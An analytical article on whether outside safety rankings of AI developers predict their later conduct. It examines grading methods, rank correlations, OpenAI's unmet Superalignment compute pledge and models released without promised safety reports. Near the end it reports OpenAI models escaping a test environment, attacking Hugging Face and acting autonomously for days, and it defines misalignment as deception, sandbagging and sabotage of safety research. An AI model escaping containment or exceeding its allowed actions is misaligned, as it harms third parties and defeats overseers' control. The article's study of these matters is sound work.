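# Do external safety rankings of AI developers predict their later conduct?

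## How AI developers are graded, and what it would mean for a grade to predict

In AI safety rankings, outside academics and nonprofits score the companies that build the most capable AI models on how well they manage the dangers those models pose. The companies usually ranked are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The scorers work mostly from what the companies publish, have no power to inspect the companies, and report their results as percentages or letter grades. The best-known ranking is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, has issued since December 2024.

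A grade describes a company on a particular date, but a customer choosing a supplier or an official deciding how closely to watch a developer cares about what the company will do next. Whether grades help predict that depends on how raters arrive at them and which facts the raters had already seen.

### The documents raters read

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It lists the capabilities the company tests for, such as helping to build biological weapons or hacking without human guidance, and the safeguards the company will apply once a model shows them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the logic a good framework should follow. The company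 picks a measurable sign of risk and a level at which that risk becomes serious, then pairs the level with a measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model reaches the risk level while the safeguards fall short, the company stops development or deployment until they meet the standard. A promise to do this is called a pause commitment.

Most of these frameworks go back to a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies pledged to write them. Twelve companies had written one when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

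A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports the safety tests a company ran on a particular model and their results. A framework is a promise about the company's models in general, so outsiders can compare it with the record of what happened with one of them. For example, if a framework commits a company to share test results and the company releases its next model without a system card, the public can see the lapse.

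### Four raters, 2023 to 2026

The UK government published 42 recommended safety practices on 27 October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international AI safety summit. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then checked the policies against the list for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Their group of 15 gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it may have met and none for each it failed. Anthropic got 82 percent of the possible points (a B), Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 (C), OpenAI 74 (C), Amazon 58 (E) and Meta 48 (F).

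This self-described rapid review scored what the companies had written down. Anthropic lost marks on auditing training data largely because the reviewers thought it had interpreted the government's request as covering only user data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost marks mainly because they had not yet published a scaling policy like Anthropic's.

Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the review's co-authors, launched his own scorecard on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that he had collected actions companies could take to improve safety and had evaluated some companies on them. He described the project as unfunded and "just me". In May 2025 he rebuilt the site with new content and a percentage in every cell. Announcing it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly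 saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent was supposed to mean, and got no reply. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, according to a notice on its front page.

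SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, published its first ratings in 2024. At first its staff scored everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, later scored only safety frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card or paper may describe something the company did only once. They also thought that counting every document could favour companies that publish a lot. They score each of 65 weighted criteria from 0 to 100 percent, in four groups that count equally (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance). Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than hedged wording such as "we may consider".

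Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18. G42 came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta, at 21 percent, finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch had put Google DeepMind at 20 percent and Meta at 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since the other raters also count things like research output and model cards. Two careful raters could therefore order the same pair of companies differently, so any finding about whether rankings predict conduct has to specify which ranking.

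The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest of the four and the only one with several comparable editions. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) came out on 11 December 2024 and covered six companies. The summer edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), followed on 17 July 2025 and covered seven. Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition, which covered eight, on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The fourth edition covered nine. Axios reported on it on 7 July 2026 in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the institute's home page still listed it in early December 2026.

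The raters borrow from one another. For the fourth edition of the Index, the institute took its framework indicators and the underlying evidence from SaferAI and built on AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research, though its own reviewers did the scoring. Because the Index and SaferAI share indicators and evidence, their agreement in ranking Anthropic first is weaker confirmation than it looks.

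### How the institute arrived at the July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rests on 37 indicators. Staff kept the 35 from the previous edition and added two, one on how companies handle major safety incidents and one on military use. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment has six, among them tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release.
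- Current Harms has nine, among them benchmark results, watermarking and the two new indicators.
- Safety Frameworks has four, which follow SaferAI's headings.
- Existential Safety has four, on plans and research for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability has four, on corporate structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing has ten, including incident reporting, public policy positions and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

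The institute chose companies based on the Arena leaderboard of AI models on 11 April 2026, continued investment in frontier systems, and geography, since it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its researchers then gathered system cards, papers, policy documents, interviews, testimony, press reports and benchmark scores. On 20 April they emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters that rarely become public, such as internal whistleblowing rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. For the first time, xAI did not.

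Answering the survey has always counted toward a company's grade. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI engaged with its questions, and the institute deducted one step from the other companies' grades in the transparency domain. If a step is a third of a letter, the deduction lowered a company's overall score by about 0.06 points, too little to have changed the rankings.

Evidence collection closed on 3 June 2026, and seven reviewers, mostly academics in machine learning and AI governance, received the grading sheets the same day. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each of their assigned domains, using an absolute standard instead of a curve. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a Current Harms grade mainly on a company's incident record while another relied on the benchmarks. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point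 scale (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, and F is 0), averaged the reviewers within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

Because the overall grade averages the domains equally, a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, a company's record of major incidents would make up 1/54 of its overall grade, or just under 2 percent. In practice they do not, and the institute reports that documented harms lowered the scores of some companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. Still, the grade mostly reflects policies, tests and disclosures, which is why critics object that such indices measure openness more than safety.

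### The grades so far

The table gives each company's letter grade, score and rank in the four editions. It also gives each edition's evidence cut-off, the date after which the institute considered no new facts. The December 2025 figures come from the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
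| *Evidence cut-off* | 27 November 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| *Companies rated* | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Anthropic | C, 2.13 (1st) | C+, 2.64 (1st) | C+, 2.67 (1st) | C+, 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | D+, 1.32 (3rd) | C, 2.10 (2nd) | C+, 2.31 (2nd) | C, 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | D+, 1.55 (2nd) | C-, 1.76 (3rd) | C, 2.08 (3rd) | C, 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | F, 0.65 (6th) | D, 1.06 (5th) | D, 1.10 (6th) | D+, 1.32 (4th) |
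| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D, 1.11 (4th) | F, 0.62 (6th) | D, 1.12 (5th) | D-, 0.88 (5th) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | not rated | D-, 0.98 (8th) | D-, 0.87 (6th) |
| xAI | D-, 0.75 (5th) | D, 1.23 (4th) | D, 1.17 (4th) | F, 0.65 (7th) |
| DeepSeek | not rated | F, 0.37 (7th) | D, 1.02 (7th) | F, 0.47 (8th) |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | not rated | F, 0.33 (9th) |

The 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, both beside a score of 2.28. The C looks right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and in every other entry in the four editions a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. The web page for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) also has a C. OpenAI's apparent drop from C+ to C is therefore a change of 0.03 points, which is too small to be meaningful.

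The same caution applies to many of the ranks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were 0.01 points apart in July 2026, and only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December 2025. The only large and stable gap separates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have held the top three places in every edition, from the other companies. That gap was 0.69 points in July 2026. Testing the Index against later conduct therefore largely means testing whether those three companies behaved better than the others.

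The scores of lower-ranked companies fluctuate. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47 within a year. Some of that movement probably comes from changes in the measurement and not in the company. The panel changed between editions, the number of indicators went from 42 to 33 to 35 to 37, and in December 2025 reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for practices that domestic regulation requires. The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because the institute held the indicators and the panel nearly constant between them.

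### What it would take for a grade to predict

In psychological testing, predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that played no part in the score. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks go on to do better in their degrees. For an AI developer, the score is the grade, and four kinds of later conduct can serve as the outcome.

A company may break a public commitment. Zhipu AI, for instance, signed the Seoul pledge, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six signatories that had still not published a framework. A company may also skip a safety document it promised to publish with a model, or publish it late. It may weaken its safety framework, for example by turning an obligation into something it "may consider". Telling a weakening from a sensible revision takes judgment, especially since, as Stelling and colleagues complain,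 companies often revise without a change log or a stated reason. Finally, a company may have a serious incident, which for the Index means a publicly reported event involving its products in which serious harm occurred or could have occurred.

These outcomes do not apply equally to every company. DeepSeek has not signed the Seoul commitments or published a framework, so it has no framework to weaken and few promises to break. A company with an F can have a cleaner record on those two outcomes than one with a C+, because it committed to less.

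Timing matters as much as the choice of outcome, because an event can test a grade only if the graders did not already know about it. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had retreated from its commitment to pause unilaterally. The change came after 8 November 2025, the evidence cut-off for the institute's December 2025 edition, so it can be used to test the C+ that Anthropic received in that edition. It cannot be used to test the C+ of July 2026, because the reviewers knew about version 3 by the cut-off of 3 June and had already taken it into account. Their first recommendation to Anthropic in that edition is to reverse the retreat. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025, and closed their assessment before version 3 appeared, so the change can also be used to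 test their score of 34 percent.

Ignoring the cut-off would make the Index appear to predict conduct it had already graded. xAI's F for Current Harms in July 2026 partly reflects reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. Counting that scandal as an outcome would link a low grade to a bad incident, but only because the incident had helped lower the grade.

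Events after an evidence cut-off may also have a small influence on grades. The institute finished scoring its summer 2025 edition in early July, about two weeks after it stopped gathering evidence, and reviewers could still follow the news during that time. The institute names events that came too late to count, such as the release of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, or of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 before the December edition. It is safer to check for such a note before using an event between a cut-off and publication to test whether a grade predicts conduct.

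### What the raters claim

None of the four raters says that its scores forecast anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped that comparison would encourage commitments, transparency and a "race to the top". The Future of Life Institute, in the fourth edition of its Index, describes the Index as an assessment of how responsibly companies are developing and deploying advanced systems, and adds that stable indicators let it track how each company's practices change. This description covers present and past conduct, so it could be true even if the grades had no predictive validity.

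Some of the raters' stated purposes do depend on companies' later conduct, though. One aim listed on the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) is to "empower the public to discern genuine safety measures from empty claims". A measure hardly seems genuine if the company drops it the first time it becomes expensive, and only later conduct can show whether that happens. Stelling and colleagues also suggest uses that call for a forecast. Investors could use their assessment to judge exposure to AI-related risks, and businesses building on a model could use it to understand liabilities they might inherit. Yet they also write that the vague commitments in current frameworks "make it difficult to predict company decisions", which suggests limited confidence that even a high-scoring framework is a good guide to what the company will do under pressure.

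Any test is also harder because the raters want to change behaviour. The institute said in its first report that the Index aims to give companies an incentive to develop AI responsibly, and every edition includes recommendations for each company. Suppose a developer gets an F, dislikes the publicity and does what the reviewers asked. Its later conduct is then better than its grade implied, so the grade counts as a failed prediction even though the ranking did what its makers wanted. A low grade followed by good behaviour could also mean that the reviewers misjudged the company, and the grades alone cannot show which happened.

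## The White House commitments: early scores against what companies did

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues graded six companies in October 2023. These are the oldest of the safety grades, so they can be compared with the longest period of later conduct. That comparison requires a separate record of how the same companies behaved afterwards. For 2024, the closest thing to such a record is a study of whether companies kept their commitments to the White House.

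In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024.

All sixteen companies made essentially the same eight commitments. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, to guard the weights of unreleased models, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies also promised to help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, to report what their models could and couldn't do, to study harms to society,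 and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The wording was also vague. For example, in the seventh commitment companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which doesn't specify how to tell whether a team had power.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

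In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team then settled the rest.

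The researchers counted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, model cards, policies and blog posts. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly because this put each company in control of its own score. A 1 therefore means they found a company document showing that it had taken the action being scored. A 0 means they found none, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got the same score as one that broke it.

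The commitment on model weights, for example, has three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI had described secure research environments and an internal tool for controlling access, but the researchers found nothing on insider threats, so it got two out of three. Anthropic also got two. It had described its security measures and an insider risk programme, but its policy discussed access controls without mentioning the weights.

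OpenAI scored highest overall, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 percent), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13.3 percent). The average was about 53 percent. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. Wang and colleagues also give that average as 22.9 percent in one place. The 17 percent matches their list of eleven companies at zero, while 22.9 percent would be right only if Palantir, which is on that list, had received full marks.

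Two features of the rubric raised some scores for reasons that have little to do with safety. Companies that make no images or audio automatically got the four points for labelling AI-generated content. Anthropic got four points this way, the same as Apple's total score. Companies could also earn two points by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The two points are too few to account for that gap.

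Companies that signed in July 2023 also averaged higher scores than those that signed in September, 69.0 percent against 44.6. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring. They suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Comparing the 2023 and 2024 rankings

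Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored six of the same companies in 2023, fourteen months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. If those scores predicted later conduct, the companies that ranked high in 2023 should also rank high at the end of 2024.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it, rank the companies on each score, giving tied companies the average of the places they share. Then take the difference *d* between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. With *n* companies, the formula is:

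$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

| Company | Score, October 2023 | Rank | Score, end of 2024 | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | 80.0% | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| Google (Google DeepMind in 2023) | 75% | 2.5 | 76.7% | 3 | -0.5 | 0.25 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 2.5 | 73.3% | 4 | -1.5 | 2.25 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 4 | 83.3% | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Amazon | 58% | 5 | 66.7% | 5.5 | -0.5 | 0.25 |
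| Meta | 48% | 6 | 66.7% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The squared differences add up to 13, so the correlation is 1 - (6 × 13)/(6 × 35) = 1 - 78/210, or about 0.63. This formula is exact only when there are no ties, and correcting for them gives 0.62. The rankings agree moderately well, but with only six companies, roughly one random ordering in ten would agree at least this well.

The correlation also depends heavily on OpenAI, which accounts for 9 of the 13 points of squared rank difference. Among the other five companies, the correlation is 0.95. In 2023 the reviewers scored companies out of 84, giving OpenAI 62 points (74 percent) and Google DeepMind and Microsoft 63 each (75 percent). If they had credited OpenAI with one more practice, it would have gained two points and moved up to second place, and the correlation would have been 0.91.

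Most of the agreement comes from Amazon and Meta, which took the bottom two places both times. For the other four companies, the same formula gives -0.25. The 2023 scores could have helped a reader predict that Amazon and Meta would score lower again, but not the order of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The comparison also cannot show whether the 2023 method would have distinguished strong companies from weak ones across the industry, because the reviewers scored none of the ten signatories that later finished below these six.

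OpenAI rose from fourth to first because it had published its Preparedness Framework by the end of 2024. It had lost marks in 2023 because the framework was not yet out, and Wang and colleagues later gave it a point for safety research for publishing it. OpenAI's 2023 score therefore partly reflected the timing of that publication.

The 2023 and 2024 scores also share some evidence. Wang and colleagues searched for anything the companies had done since the start of 2023, including things that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had already read. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, raised its 2023 score and also earned it the 2024 point for an insider risk programme. The correlation between the scores therefore overstates how well the 2023 ranking predicted later conduct.

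### Do the scores measure conduct or disclosure?

A larger objection, which applies even to the evidence that the two studies don't share, is that both rely on what companies choose to publish. A company with plenty of policy staff in 2023 probably still had them in 2024 and kept producing the kind of documents that earn points. The correlation could therefore be positive even if the scores had nothing to do with how safely companies behaved.

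EleutherAI, a research group that releases its AI models openly, made an early version of this argument in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). It criticized a Stanford index that scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Wang and colleagues modeled their method on that index, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

EleutherAI argued that the index mostly measures how well a company documents a commercial product. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 percent, including half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although EleutherAI thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model. EleutherAI called the index "mostly pay-to-win" because a company could hire people to write a document for every item on the list, and its score would rise "regardless of their actual practices". It compared AI developers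 to a gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be a good idea but doesn't make the company more transparent.

Some of the critics had a stake in the matter because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an openly released model that they thought the index had underrated. Their own rescoring gave it 85 percent. They argued that the index failed to measure transparency, and they did not discuss whether it could predict anything. Still, the pay-to-win argument is stronger against a safety score than against a transparency score, because publishing a document is at least a form of transparency, while a company can publish a document about safe practices without following them.

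The raters reply that outsiders have little else to go on. Wang and colleagues concede that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, since only the sixth commitment required public reporting. They still think it fair to judge companies on disclosure, because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. They recommend requiring companies that make such promises in future to publish a report on what they did about each one, for example after six months. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also had access only to what the companies chose to disclose.

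This is a good reason for scoring what companies publish, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the scores are still ambiguous. The clearest case is the 17 percent for security of model weights. Most signatories may protect their weights badly. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping an attacker, and the scores don't distinguish careless companies from discreet ones. Researchers who study ratings of companies' environmental and social records worry about the same problem.

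Some of the points do reflect more than what companies wrote. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. An outside party could confirm those agreements, and the companies gave up some control by signing them. The objection would be weaker if more of the 30 indicators were like this.

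The rubric also had no way to lower a score for bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues credited a company for constructive steps even if it was also doing something contradictory. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Scoring companies this way can show how many kinds of effort they have advertised, but it will miss most broken promises. The 2024 ranking is therefore best read as a second set of grades, and its agreement with the first is better evidence of whether raters see companies alike than of what the companies did.

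### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A real test needs evidence that the company did not control, and reporters obtained some about OpenAI. On 5 July 2023, in the same month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI made a separate promise about safety research. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used for AI research.

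Ten months later, in mid-May 2024, OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. Leike resigned two days afterwards, and the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. He had spoken to about six anonymous sources familiar with its work.

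According to these sources, the team got far less than 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, allocated through the company's ordinary budget, which was reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for more chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Leike gave a similar account under his own name, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute".

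In April 2026 Tech Brew, a technology news outlet, summarised a New Yorker investigation which reported that the team had received only an estimated 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but it did answer five senators who wrote to it in July 2024. Their first question, in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), was whether the company planned to honour the 20 percent commitment. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says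 Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, describing the commitment as at least 20 percent for safety efforts "across the entire company".

The wording of the 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. OpenAI spread the compute "over the next four years" and said that it expected many teams to contribute. Under a literal reading, the company has until July 2027 to use a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. That amount becomes a smaller share of its total as it buys more chips. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the fourth year.

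But OpenAI also said in the announcement that the compute was for solving the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. "Safety efforts across the entire company" is a much wider category that could include testing current products, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet", which is hard to reconcile with refusing most of the team's requests for chips. Even if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it closed the team before the first year was over. The company may yet meet the letter of the pledge, but the team did not get the support that the announcement led people to expect.

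Neither set of scores reflected this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called OpenAI's safety research excellent in October 2023. If the one source is right about the team's early months, the team was already short of compute by then. Wang and colleagues accepted evidence until seven months after the Fortune report, but their rules excluded press coverage. They gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research and ranked it first.

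The case doesn't show that OpenAI treated safety research worse than its lower-scoring rivals did. Outsiders could detect the shortfall because OpenAI had promised a specific percentage and people inside were willing to talk to a reporter. A company that never named a figure could have given its safety team just as few resources without breaking any promise.

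## Models released without the promised safety documents or safeguards

Outsiders learned how little computing power OpenAI's safety team had received only because insiders talked to a reporter. Promises to publish documents are easier to check, since anyone can look for a system card on the day a model comes out. In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI both released models without system cards. In February 2026, critics accused both companies of skipping steps in their own safety frameworks.

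The first edition of the AI Safety Index used evidence up to 27 November 2024, before any of these episodes. Anthropic ranked first with a C, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received a D+, and Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta ranked below them. If those grades predicted later documentation, Anthropic should have been the most reliable publisher, Google and OpenAI should have had similar, weaker records, and Meta should have done worst.

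### A late card and a missing one

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and said it beat competing models on industry benchmarks, but published no model card. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. It pointed out that Google's announcement never used the word "safety", and contrasted the company with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published on 9 April, described the omission as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

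Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. In it, Google described the model as a preview and said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on dangerous capability evaluations was "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

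The complaint came up again in August, when the activist group PauseAI published a letter from British parliamentarians to Google DeepMind. According to Fortune (2025), the parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had signed at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government AI safety institutes had taken part in testing.

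Google had published a model card by then, so the dispute was about timing. A promise to "publicly report" leaves some room to argue about the deadline. But a card published three weeks after the model comes too late to help customers who have already decided to use it, and the first version did not include the dangerous capability report, which was to come even later.

OpenAI, by contrast, never intended to publish a card for its GPT-4.1 family. It released the models on 14 April 2025 and said they outperformed some of its existing ones, particularly on programming. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore get no separate card (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

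Releasing minor models without a long safety report may be reasonable, since a company can hardly write one for each, but OpenAI decided for itself which models needed one. When it later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported how well the model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, a harder academic test, behind OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini and o3. A system card would normally give developers that sort of comparison when they first choose a model.

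Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". Together, the labels "experimental", "preview" and "not a frontier model" applied to three releases in the first months of 2025.

### SB 53 makes following a framework a legal duty

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked only bad publicity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

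Those large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. They must review it at least once a year, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of one, by the day they make it available. The report must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment that the framework requires.

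The attorney general enforces these rules and can seek up to $1 million per violation (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). The law lists the topics a framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate, less detailed document for SB 53 instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

The first dispute under the new law began within weeks, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the framework, OpenAI will not release a model with a High rating until it has put safeguards in place.

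OpenAI did put some safeguards in place. According to its *Cyber Safety* page for developers, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable of hacking. These measures protect against people who misuse the model. The framework also describes safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself behaves deceptively, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

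Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said that a High cybersecurity rating triggers the misalignment safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

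Critics disputed OpenAI's reading of the rule and its evidence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler had reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and one of its earlier, weaker models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help. The Midas Project said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

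That last argument is the hardest for OpenAI to answer. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model, the company wrote that it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future", so it had time to amend the framework. Instead, it explained its interpretation in the system card for the model that the stricter reading would have held back.

In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed that interpretation itself. Gallagher notes that on page 29 of the card, OpenAI acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. She also notes that OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", which would give a different impression to a reader who stopped there.

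The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026), Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it does not prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier, but it means OpenAI could no longer rely on the same exemption for its newer models.

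### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the unpublished evaluations

A week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model. As Gallagher quotes it, the framework also requires one for updates that bring "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

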